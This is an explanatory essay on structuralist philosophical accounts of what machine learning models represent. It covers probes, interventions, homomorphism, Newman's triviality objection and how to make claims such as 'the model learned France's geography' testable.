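# What machine learning models represent: structuralist accounts and how to test them

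## What it means to say that a model represents something

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers routinely describe as representing things such as the subject of a sentence, a colour or a position on a map. Structuralist accounts of representation, which come from the philosophy of mind, try to make that description precise. They hold that a model represents a domain when relations among the model's internal states mirror relations in the domain, roughly as distances between dots on a map mirror distances between cities. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, traces the comparison of beliefs with maps back to Frank Ramsey in 1931.

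It can be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it contains such a map. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. The best of them chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map the team reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network, which they call TaxiGPT, and found an accurate map. Most of its illegal turns came from errors in placing the taxi on that map, which routes alone cannot distinguish from errors in the map itself.

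### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the numbers the units compute change with the input.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture activations, as points in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. TaxiGPT has 48 layers of 1,600 units each, so every step of a ride yields 48 points, each in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Structuralist accounts draw on relations between points, such as how close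 together they are. In a language model, the words "country", "town" and "city" might give one cluster of points, and "income", "payment" and "costs" another.

Language models get their weights mainly from predicting text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Pretraining rewards only predicting the right next token, but rankings can also reward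 getting a fact right. This difference is relevant to what the model's internal states are about.

To find out what an activation holds, researchers use a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to read a property off another model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. The one in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reads the position of a point on a grid from an activation h of d numbers:

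ŷ = Wh + b

Here ŷ is the probe's estimate of the two grid coordinates. W is a table of 2 × d numbers that set how much each entry of h counts towards each coordinate, and b is a pair of constants. Researchers fit W and b on some activations and test the estimates on others. Accurate estimates show that the activations contain information about the coordinates, but not that the network uses it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises this caution about decoding the locations of cities from language models.

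To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an activation to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". A probe can learn to tell from the activation whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose researchers then erase that information and leave the rest alone. If the model stops matching verbs to subjects, it was relying on what they erased. Lasri and colleagues found this result in a 2022 experiment. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with position. They shifted the taxi's encoded location to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, it did so in at least one test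 scene.

### Vehicle, target and content

Talk of "representation" can conflate three things that philosophers distinguish. The *vehicle* is the internal state or structure that represents. The *target* is the domain, or part of a domain, that the vehicle represents. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about the target, and it can be true or false. In TaxiGPT, the vehicle is a pattern in the activation, the target is the street network, and the content at a given step is something like "the taxi is at this corner". Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that one can discuss vehicles without settling what content they carry, or whether they carry any. This makes vehicles a convenient place to start an investigation.

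Vehicles in a network are usually not single neurons. TaxiGPT, for example, distinguishes 4,516 intersections with only 1,600 numbers, so it cannot have one number for each. Each intersection instead corresponds to a direction in the activation space, and these directions overlap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that vehicles in networks are generally not even sets of neurons.

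*Misrepresentation* occurs when a representation's content is false. Sometimes the activation in TaxiGPT best matches the wrong intersection, and the network may then output a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's actual location. Most of these errors still lead to a legal turn, because the network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. Counting bad outputs therefore misses some of the errors.

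A theory of content can easily fail to allow for error. Martínez considers a toy theory on which the content of a state is whatever caused it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state in an observer. The theory then gives that state the content "red, or white under a red lamp", which is true in both cases, so the state can never be false. Theories of content therefore add something to the causal link, usually a function, which is what the state is supposed to track given the evolution or training that produced it.

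### Four towns on a road

To illustrate the structuralist idea, suppose towns A, B, C and D lie along a straight road at 0, 1, 2 and 4 km. When a model processes the name of one of these towns, the first number in its activation at some layer is 1 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C and 9 for D. The four activations are the vehicles, and the road with its towns is the target. The other numbers in each activation don't matter for now.

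Each coordinate is twice the position plus 1. A linear probe can recover the positions 0, 1, 2 and 4 by halving each coordinate and subtracting one half. This mapping preserves some relations between the positions but not others.

| Relation | On the road | In the first coordinate | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B, C, D | 1 < 3 < 5 < 9 | Yes |
| Betweenness | B lies between A and C | 3 lies between 1 and 5 | Yes |
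| Ratio of distances | C to D (2 km) is twice A to B (1 km) | 9 − 5 = 4 is twice 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Distance as a number | A to B is 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | No |
| Ratio of positions | D's position (4) is twice C's (2) | 9 is not twice 5 | No |

The two failures are less serious than they look. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives position on a line as an example of an interval scale, on which the unit and zero point are chosen and only ratios of intervals do not depend on that choice. Temperature in Celsius is another example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Similarly, "D's position is twice C's" holds only because someone chose to count kilometres from A. The model's coordinate has a different zero and unit, but it keeps everything about the layout that does not depend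 on them.

The example also illustrates error and intervention. If the coordinate represents position but comes out as 3 when the model is given "C", the model has misrepresented C as being at B. If a researcher changes the coordinate from 3 to 5 while the model is calculating the distance from B to D, the answer should drop from 3 km to 2 km, provided that the model uses this coordinate in the calculation.

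### Homomorphism and isomorphism

The mathematical term for a map that preserves relations is *homomorphism*. Take a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and a set of things in the target with a relation S among them. Artiga states the definition for a function f that assigns each vehicle to a thing in the target and leaves nothing in the target out. The function is a homomorphism if, for every pair of vehicles v₁ and v₂,

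R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

In the town example, R can be "has a smaller first coordinate than" and S can be "comes earlier on the road than". The mapping takes each activation to its town, and the condition holds for every pair. The definition extends directly to relations among more than two things, such as betweenness, which relates three, and ratios of distances, which relate four.

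Artiga first gives a looser, one-way version, which requires only that if R holds between two vehicles, S holds between their towns. That is very easy to satisfy. If R is "differs by less than 1 in the first coordinate", for example, no two of the four activations stand in this relation, so the one-way condition holds whatever S is. The two-way version rules this out, and Rizza (2025) calls a map that meets it a strong homomorphism.

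An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one homomorphism, so no two vehicles share a target. The four-town map is an isomorphism, but most recent authors require only a homomorphism, for two reasons.

One is redundancy. Suppose town B has an old name and a new one, and the two names give activations with the same first coordinate but different values elsewhere. Both activations stand for B and the order of the towns is intact, but the map is no longer one-to-one. It would be odd to say that the model has stopped representing the road. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory, who had earlier used a form of isomorphism, concedes the point and calls the ban on redundancy "a very strange condition".

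The other reason is that vehicles can have limited resolution. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley imagines a thermometer whose column rises in whole centimetres from 0 to 100. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so no one-to-one match can exist, yet it still represents temperature. Maley maps the target to the vehicles, whereas Artiga maps the vehicles to the target. If the map is many-to-one, Artiga's direction allows two activations for one town, while Maley's allows one activation for two places, such as C and a farm ten metres further on. *Structural correspondence* is the general name for a relation-preserving map in either direction.

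These definitions allow R and S to be different kinds of relation. Suppes and Zinnes match the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, ordered by "at most", with 20, 4, 1 and −5, ordered by "at least". The two structures are isomorphic even though one list rises and the other falls. Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which closeness between activations for colour words corresponded, modestly but beyond chance, to similarity between the colours.

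Someone free to choose relations after seeing the numbers can find a match almost anywhere. In the four-town case, towns whose coordinates differ by 2 are always 1 km apart, so even distance is preserved if one matches "2 apart" with "1 km apart". The ratio of positions can also be preserved, with the contrived relation "twice as large once you have subtracted 1 from both". Philosophers therefore add conditions beyond the match itself, the main one being that the system uses the match.

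### Two senses of "representation"

Machine learning researchers mostly use the word "representation" in an engineering sense, for any internal encoding that is useful for some operation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares usage across several fields and finds that the most permissive concept requires only that a state carry information. Under that concept, every layer of a network represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter concepts require that the information be useful, that it be in a usable format, such as one a linear probe can read, or that the system actually use it. Baker and colleagues do not rank these concepts, since each suits a different kind of research.

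In the philosophical sense, a representation must have content that can be wrong, and carrying information is not enough for that. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. This person reaches left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a concept of representation based only on information cannot account for the error. We need the philosophical sense to talk about a model's beliefs, because a belief is a kind of representation that can be false.

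Problems arise when evidence that a model represents something in the engineering sense is used to conclude that it does so in the philosophical sense. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) find this problem in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). Huh and colleagues reported that, as models grow, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and took this as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that two models' organising inputs alike does not settle what either model's states stand for. They also doubt how much alignment there is. Chance matches are more likely in larger models, and when Gröger and colleagues (2026) controlled for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, though some more modest ones remained.

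Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* that a system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because it could not memorise a response to every possible input. His example is a photograph of his cat with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. There are more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. This is a good reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but it does not show which structure a particular network has.

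Not everyone makes the capacity for error part of the test. Harding (2023) includes misrepresentation among the criteria for representation in language models, because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The disagreement is about what a tester has to demonstrate, and both positions allow that representations can be false.

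### What a tester has to find out

Martínez distinguishes the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what its content is. Someone testing a structural claim about a model has to answer other questions before these two, and the order matters because each answer relies on the ones before it.

1. What is the claim? It has to name the activations, the relation among them and the relation in the target. "The first coordinate preserves the order of the towns" is a weaker claim than "it preserves ratios of distance". Had D's coordinate been 6 instead of 9, the weaker claim would still be true and the stronger one false.
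2. Is the match real? Four towns can come out in 24 orders, and two of these (forwards and backwards) follow the road. If the order in each coordinate were random, about 133 of 1,600 coordinates would line up with the road by luck.
3. Does the model use the match? A probe cannot answer this. Changing the coordinate and watching the distances that the model gives can.
4. What does the structure stand for? It might be the road. It might also be a pattern in the text the model learned from, if writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together.

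## Stating the claim: which model, which structure, and whether it is found or imposed

The claim that a language model "has learned the geography of France" can be read in several ways. It could mean that the whole model serves as a guide to France, as an atlas does, or that some activation inside it encodes where the towns are. It could be about France itself or about the way people write about France. And it could mean that the model learned this geography from the data, or that the design of the network or the probe imposed it. These readings need different evidence, so a tester has to choose one before measuring anything.

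### The whole model or a state inside it

Scientists use a model, such as a set of equations, a city map or a scale model of a harbour, to learn about its target without examining the target directly. Philosophers of science call this *surrogative inference*, and several have asked whether a trained neural network represents its target in the same way.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, answers with a qualified yes. The numbers that enter and leave a network stand for features of something in the world, such as a player's height and points per game, so the network as a whole has a target. How finely it represents that target is a matter of degree. In a linear regression,

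y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε,

nearly every term has a meaning. If y is points per game and x₁ is height in centimetres, β₁ is the number of extra points that go with each extra centimetre when the other variables stay the same. Lattice gases, which physicists have used to simulate fluids, are very different. In these models time moves in steps and everything happens on a flat grid. The large-scale flow comes out right even though no real fluid is built like that. Duede thinks deep networks are also highly idealised models. They represent their targets, but we have no good reason to believe that their units or layers represent parts of those targets.

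Duede discusses a 2018 network by Jha and colleagues that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements). Its first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and the team concluded that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede replies that this reading assumes from the start that the layers have such contents. Heat maps of the image regions that matter to a classifier have a similar problem. A map that highlights an eagle's beak suggests that the network relies on beaks, but a classifier can also succeed by detecting the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Duede adds that because every unit contributes to every output, retraining the network changes what each unit does, which makes it hard to see how a single unit could have a fixed meaning.

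The point about retraining is weaker against structuralist accounts than against accounts that give each unit a meaning, because rotating a set of points changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. Two training runs could therefore differ in every unit and still produce the same relations among activations. Duede was also judging the evidence available in early 2023. The intervention on TaxiGPT's encoded location has since provided the kind of evidence about an internal state that Duede found missing, but only for one network. Duede's caution still seems right for networks that nobody has tested this way.

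Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks to toy models to argue that a model can represent something without resembling it much. In 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled segregation on a checkerboard, where each resident moves if too few neighbours are of the same kind. The board ends up segregated even if this preference is weak. No city works like that, since the model makes moving free and leaves out institutional racism. But it still supports the true conclusion that weak preferences make real cities susceptible to segregation. Sullivan adopts James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target.

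Sullivan applies this to a network that detects skin cancer. Its developers resized each photograph to 299 × 299 pixels, which makes the input less like the mole, but a suitable key can account for the resizing. In the key's first step, an interpretability method identifies the features that drove the classification. The second step links those features to a claim about melanoma, such as that certain differences in pigment can indicate it. Sullivan grants that nobody may know the key for a particular network.

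Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks this is normal. People who use Schelling's board reason about its parts, with a counter standing for a household and a square for a home, whereas people who use a typical network feed in data and read off a prediction. Kieval concludes that generic networks, standard designs that researchers apply with little theory about the subject, do not represent their targets on any account that requires a mapping between parts of the model and parts of the target. More permissive accounts require only that scientists be justified in drawing conclusions about the target from the model. Generic networks might satisfy the loosest of these, but so would almost any reliable source of predictions, so calling a network a representation in that sense would tell us very little.

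Kieval makes an exception for networks whose design incorporates theory about the target. The main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Its architecture pushes its estimates of the distances between amino acids towards satisfying the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Constraints like this give scientists some reason to trust that the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot interpret its activations.

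Probes and interventions can show that a network uses information about position, for example, but they can't show that people can use the network to reason about the target, which is Kieval's question. TaxiGPT's activations contain an accurate street map, but the map reconstructed from its routes was poor. So a network's internal state can represent the streets even when the network is a bad guide to them.

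### What a whole language model might represent

AlphaFold2's target is clearly proteins. With language models, philosophers disagree about what the target is.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a model's target, in general, depends on norms of proper use, which come from the model's makers, institutions or settled practice. Resemblance alone does not fix the target, because an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. The user's intentions do not fix it either. Someone who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and their intention does not make it a map of Brussels.

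The makers of language models remove insults and sexual content from the training text and judge the quality of the rest by its similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then train the model further to respond like a helpful assistant. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have defined. On this view, if the model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word and not for a kind of astronomical object. A fluent falsehood about Venus does not misrepresent Venus, because the model's target is appropriate text.

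This conclusion depends on what the norms are. Developers also train models on rankings that can reward getting facts right, and many people use chatbots to look things up. Ruyant considers it misuse, encouraged by vendors, to treat the output as a direct description of the world. But if developers and settled practice set the norms, it is unclear how a use that both support can be misuse. Ruyant answers that many people use the models mainly for language tasks and do not take the conversation seriously. A survey of users could test this claim.

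Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models can represent language itself, or at least its *modal structure*. Modal facts are about what could, must or would happen, as well as what does. Kepler's model of the solar system captures some of these facts, such as that Venus must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. It captures less than Newton's model, which includes the force of gravity. Similarly, a language model might capture which sentences are possible or likely without containing the mechanism by which people produce them.

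Part of their evidence is a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues, who trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. The network was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with up to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". The team had labelled the training examples for this task, so the result does not show that ordinary text prediction teaches the same thing. Manning and colleagues (2020) provide more relevant evidence from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They found components that specialised in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

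Ruyant accepts this evidence about grammar, so the disagreement is about everything else in the model. A language model can also list the planets, explain why Pluto is no longer one of them, and behave like an assistant. Ladyman and Nefdt can treat these as surplus structure, features of a model that represent nothing in the target. Ruyant counts them as part of what the makers built the model to represent. No measurement of activations could settle this, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the network's internals and still disagree about which of them matter.

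### Found or imposed

Structure found inside a network can be structure its designers built in, as Kieval's example of AlphaFold2 illustrates. If the design pushes distances to respect the triangle inequality, finding that they respect it mostly reflects the design and is little evidence of what the network learned from proteins.

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about scientific theories: whether their structure belongs to nature or comes from us. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman soon objected that knowing only this would be knowing almost nothing. In 1989 John Worrall used an idea similar to Russell's to reconcile the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true with the argument that many successful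 theories have turned out to be false. He argued that a theory's mathematical structure often survives even when scientists abandon the objects it describes. For example, in the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by treating light as vibrations in an ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism yields the same equations.

Worrall claimed that scientific knowledge is knowledge of structure. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman, who co-wrote the work on language models, and Don Ross made the stronger claim that structure is what fundamentally exists, and that individual things have no existence apart from it.

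Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, defines four positions that draw on this history and applies them to neural networks. The right-hand column applies each position to the four towns on a road, whose order the model's first coordinate preserves.

| Position | Culcu's definition | The four towns |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Structures exist in nature and science discovers them | The towns really have this order, and training picked it up |
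| Structural idealism | People impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions | The order in the coordinate is a useful product of how people built, trained and probed the model |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist, and entities are mere nodes in them | There is nothing more to a town or an activation than its place in the order |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Structures are abstract mathematical objects, and entities exist but their positions define them | The towns and activations exist, and both fit the same abstract order |

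Philosophers of mathematics use "eliminative structuralism" differently, for the view that structures are not objects in their own right. A view can combine two of the four positions, because realism and idealism differ on where structure comes from, while the other two differ on the things that structure relates. Ladyman and Ross, for example, are realists about structure who also deny that there are independent things, so they fit two rows of the table.

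In an actual network, structure can be partly found and partly imposed. TaxiGPT stores intersections close together if they have the same legal turns. Which turns are legal is a fact about Manhattan that the network learned from its data. But nothing about Manhattan makes legal turns a better basis for closeness than, say, building height. TaxiGPT uses legal turns because its developers trained it to predict a taxi's next move. Researchers who claim that a network represents a structure should therefore say which relation they mean and ask whether it came from the data, the training task or the architecture.

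### Whether success is evidence of found structure

The argument that success would otherwise be a miracle also applies to AI. If a network predicts the weather well, the simplest explanation may be that it has captured something about the weather. How strong this argument is depends on how common accurate networks are in the first place. By Bayes' theorem,

P(accurate | successful) = P(successful | accurate) × P(accurate) / P(successful).

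Suppose 90% of accurate systems succeed and 10% of inaccurate ones do. If 100 out of 1,000 systems are accurate, 90 of those succeed, but so do 90 of the 900 inaccurate ones. A successful system then has a 50% chance of being accurate. If 500 of the 1,000 are accurate, 450 of the 500 successful systems are accurate, so the chance is 90%.

One can estimate the share of accurate systems, a, from the overall success rate, s. With the same percentages, s = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), so a = (s − 0.1) / 0.8. A success rate of 18% means that 10% of systems are accurate, and a success rate of 50% means that half are. But s is hard to find out because researchers rarely publish the networks that failed.

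The 10% may also be too low. Duede cites a finding that image classifiers often rely on patterns that mean nothing to people but carry over from the training images to the test images, so they succeed on the test without capturing what a person would call the object. In an older example from Ladyman and Nefdt, the best Earth-centred models in astronomy predicted the planets' motions to several significant figures. Success on data unlike the training data is better evidence, since such patterns are less likely to hold there.

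*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues only that predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, which would be representations if they were about something. The same team had previously argued that predictive success supports the claim that a system represents its target. Their example is GraphCast, a system that forecasts the weather. The newer claim is more plausible because it leaves open whether GraphCast's internal states have any content, and anti-realists can accept it too. But it gives a tester only a reason to start looking, because good forecasts do not show which activations matter or which relations among them match the weather.

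### Culcu's decision tree

Culcu applied a decision tree with three criteria to published papers to find out which of the four positions machine learning researchers assume when they write about representations.

1. *Entity elimination.* A paper may treat neurons, features, weights and layers as things in their own right, for example by calling a neuron a detector of edges. Or it may treat them only as nodes in a web of relations, which is the mark of eliminative structuralism.
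2. *Source of structure.* Words such as "uncover" and "reveal" suggest that the authors think of structure as discovered, and so does checking results against a known ground truth. Words such as "construct" and "design" suggest that they think of it as imposed, and so does an emphasis on architecture and training. A paper that keeps its entities and treats structure as imposed counts as structural idealism.
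3. *Mode of existence.* This applies only if the paper treats structure as discovered. Claims about particular datasets, and concern about what happens when the data change, suggest patterns in the physical world, which fits structural realism. Theorems about what networks in general can compute suggest abstract mathematical objects, which fits non-eliminative structuralism.

Culcu searched four databases for well-cited papers from 2005 to 2025. Two rounds of screening narrowed these to 27 and then 10, and the final analysis covered 5. Culcu classified three as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism and none as structural realism. Culcu concludes that the field has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic outlook, in which networks construct useful representations rather than discover truths.

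Five papers are too few to support a conclusion about a whole field. Even if 45% of all papers were realist, a random sample of five would contain no realist paper about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Culcu also didn't choose the papers at random, but partly because they could be understood without specialist knowledge. Four of the five are surveys or essays on interpretability, explainable reinforcement learning and scientific realism, not reports of what someone found inside a network. Realist papers are also easy to find elsewhere, such as Huh and colleagues' paper proposing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

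The coding is also open to question. Culcu did all of it alone and acknowledges that nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. Culcu explains only one verdict in detail, the classification of Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as idealist. The evidence is a passage saying that people want interpretations of models because their real goals differ from the formal goals of training. Culcu takes this to show that Lipton sees the structure of the representations as imposed. But someone could agree with Lipton about why people want interpretations and still think that networks discover real patterns.

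A larger sample and more coders would fix some of these problems, but the tree would still classify what authors write. If one team reports that it "uncovered" the order of the four towns in a coordinate and another that it "constructed" a scale for them, the two reports can be classified differently even when the activations are the same. No activation could confirm or refute either classification. The tree may help readers spot assumptions in a paper, but it cannot be used to determine whether a network's structure is found or imposed.

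Culcu's decision tree is a flowchart for sorting papers. Its name can also mislead, because decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, uses tree diagrams to show choices, chances and payoffs.

### Making a vague claim testable

"The model has learned the geography of France" becomes testable once someone fills in what it leaves out. One way to do so is:

> When the model processes the last token of a French town's name, a linear probe can read two coordinates, Wh + b, from the model's activation h at layer 20. In at least 90% of comparisons between two pairs of towns, the pair that is closer together in these coordinates is also closer together on the ground. The comparisons use 50 towns that were not used to fit W and b.

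This claim is about an internal state, so it could be true even if the model gave terrible directions. The vehicles are the activations at layer 20, the target is the towns on the ground, and the relation is "closer together than". Fifty towns form 1,225 pairs, which allow 749,700 comparisons. A probe that placed the towns at random would get about half of the comparisons right on average, and a result of 70% would refute the claim. The claim requires only the order of the distances to match, not their ratios, so a map that stretched some regions could still pass. Both eliminative and non-eliminative structuralists could accept the claim because it doesn't depend on whether towns exist apart from their relations.

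Determining whether the structure is found or imposed requires separate tests. One is to fit the same kind of probe to a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe also reached 90%, training would not be needed to explain the result, and the likely source would be the architecture, the way the names are split into tokens, or the probe itself. A more demanding test is to train a copy on text in which the town names have been consistently swapped, so that everything written about Lyon is now about "Brest". If the geography comes from the data, the new model's coordinates should put "Brest" where Lyon is. Retraining a large model would be expensive, but a small one would do for a first attempt.

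## Why a matching structure is not enough, and what philosophers add

If the test on French towns succeeds, towns whose activations are close together are also close together on the ground, and the model contains a structural correspondence with France. Few philosophers think this is enough for the model to represent France, because structural correspondences are extremely easy to find. Newman (1928) proved this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world.

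### Newman's proof

Take any set of vehicles, an equally large set of things in the target, and a relation S among those things. Pair the two sets one to one in any way you like, and write f(v) for the thing paired with vehicle v. Now define a relation R on the vehicles:

R(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when S(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

With this R, f is an isomorphism by definition, whatever the vehicles are and however you paired them. The proof works because logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a two-place relation. "Taller than", for example, is the set of all pairs of people in which the first is taller.

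Four vehicles form 16 ordered pairs, counting each vehicle's pair with itself. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations, and one of them always has the pattern you want. Suppose that a second coordinate of the activations for the four towns is 7 for A, 2 for B, 9 for C and 4 for D. These numbers look nothing like the road. But let R be this set of pairs:

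{(7, 2), (7, 9), (7, 4), (2, 9), (2, 4), (9, 4)}

One second coordinate bears R to another exactly when its town comes earlier on the road. Under R, the second coordinate preserves the order of the towns as perfectly as the first coordinate (1, 3, 5, 9) does under "less than". The claim that some relation among these activations has the structure of the road is therefore true of any four activations, or any four pebbles, and from it we learn only how many there are. Newman reached the same conclusion about Russell's account of the physical world.

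Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London to show why a matching structure is not enough. Under some mapping, the pebbles corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India even before the Survey of India mapped the country. The survey was still a huge achievement, because it produced maps on which distance on the page, which people can easily see, matched distance on the ground, which they cared about.

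A researcher testing a model is in a better position than Russell, because they can inspect the activations and name a relation, such as numerical order, before comparing it with anything. The claim can then be false. For example, sorting by the second coordinate gives B, D, A, C, which isn't the order of the road. But the researcher still needs a reason for choosing that relation over the other 65,535.

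### Restricting the relations

One reply to Newman is to admit only natural relations. Newman considered a version that excludes "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the things they do. The set of six pairs above is fictitious. But Newman imagined four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a pattern that links a to each of the others. The relation "named in letters of different alphabets" produces this pattern, and it is trivial but not fictitious. To exclude it, we would have to distinguish trivial relations from important ones, and Newman saw no way to do that when all we know about the relations is what they link.

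Maley's test is stricter and counts a relation as natural only if it follows the order of the magnitudes. A thermometer's column might, for example, stand at 12 cm for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C. Someone could define a relation on these heights that preserves the order of the temperatures, but "taller than" does not, so Maley does not count the device as a structural representation.

This naturalness test still admits too much. The numerical order of values within a coordinate is as natural as any relation, and in a large layer many coordinates could match the order of the towns by chance. The test can also exclude too much. Shea points out that the sounds of "one", "two" and "three" have no natural order. When a child learns to recite them, they acquire a new relation, because each word now prompts the next, and the child can use this relation to count. A test that considered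 only natural relations among the sounds would miss it.

Another reply is to admit only causal relations. Newman thought that Russell could escape the objection by saying that we directly know what it is for two events to be causally close. This would have been a serious concession for Russell, because we would then know something besides structure, but it matters little to someone testing a network, who doesn't need to claim that structure is all we know. However, the relations in the target may not be causal. "Comes earlier on the road than" is not a causal relation between towns, and neither is similarity between colours, so the restriction would exclude ordinary maps.

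A modal version requires that the structures would still have matched if the facts had been different. For instance, if town C had been at 3 km, its first coordinate would have had to be 7. This requirement rules out lucky matches, but checking it may mean retraining the network on altered data. It also means that the relation among the vehicles carries information about the towns, so it is hard to say what the structural account adds to an account based on information.

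In reply, most recent authors favour admitting only relations that the system itself computes or responds to. If later layers subtract one town's coordinate from another's, the difference between coordinates is admissible, but the arbitrary set of six pairs is not. The same activations could therefore represent the road in one network and nothing in another that ignores them. That seems acceptable, since activations that a network ignores cannot guide what it does.

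Triviality can return, however, if the relation among the symbols depends on how they are interpreted. In 1990 the psychologist Randy Gallistel proposed that content depends on a "functioning isomorphism", which a brain uses to solve problems about its environment. Gallistel included cases where the relation among the symbols exists only through a code for interpreting them, as with written numerals that stand for masses. Shea objects that this would let in a look-up table, which stores a separate reaction to each symbol, because one could always use similarities among the reactions to define a relation on the symbols. Shea therefore requires the relation to exist independently of what later processing does with the symbols.

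This reply also restricts only the vehicles. Even a relation that the system computes can match many structures in the world, so something else must determine which one the system represents.

### From a reader to a mechanism

Chris Swoyer's 1991 account linked structural representation to surrogative inference, or learning about a target from its representation. This works because the representation preserves relations in the target. If distances on a map match distances on the ground, for example, the shorter of two routes on the map is also shorter on the ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists surrogative inference among the conditions that any account of scientific representation must meet.

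Two of its other conditions show why a matching structure is not enough. First, a representation can be inaccurate, but an isomorphism cannot, because a mapping that fails to preserve the relations is not an isomorphism. Second, representation has a direction. A photograph of cracks in an aeroplane's wing represents the wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. An isomorphism from activations to towns has no such direction, because its inverse is an isomorphism from towns to activations.

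Reasoning from a map normally takes a person to read it, and a neural network has no person inside it. In 1996 Robert Cummins described a driverless car that uses a map that nobody reads. A card inside the car has a slit along its length, and a pin in the slit steers the front wheels. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card along as the car moves. The car turns right where the slit lies to the right of centre. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets to the end without hitting the sides.

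In Shea's account, the car starts with the pin at the place on the card that corresponds to its place on the track. The turning of the axle then indicates how far the car has gone, and the mechanism moves the card by a corresponding length. The slit's position there sets the wheels. The car relies on the match between lengths on the card and lengths on the track because it does not detect where it is after the start. If it detected its location at every moment, the same card could steer it just as well, but the car would no longer rely on that match.

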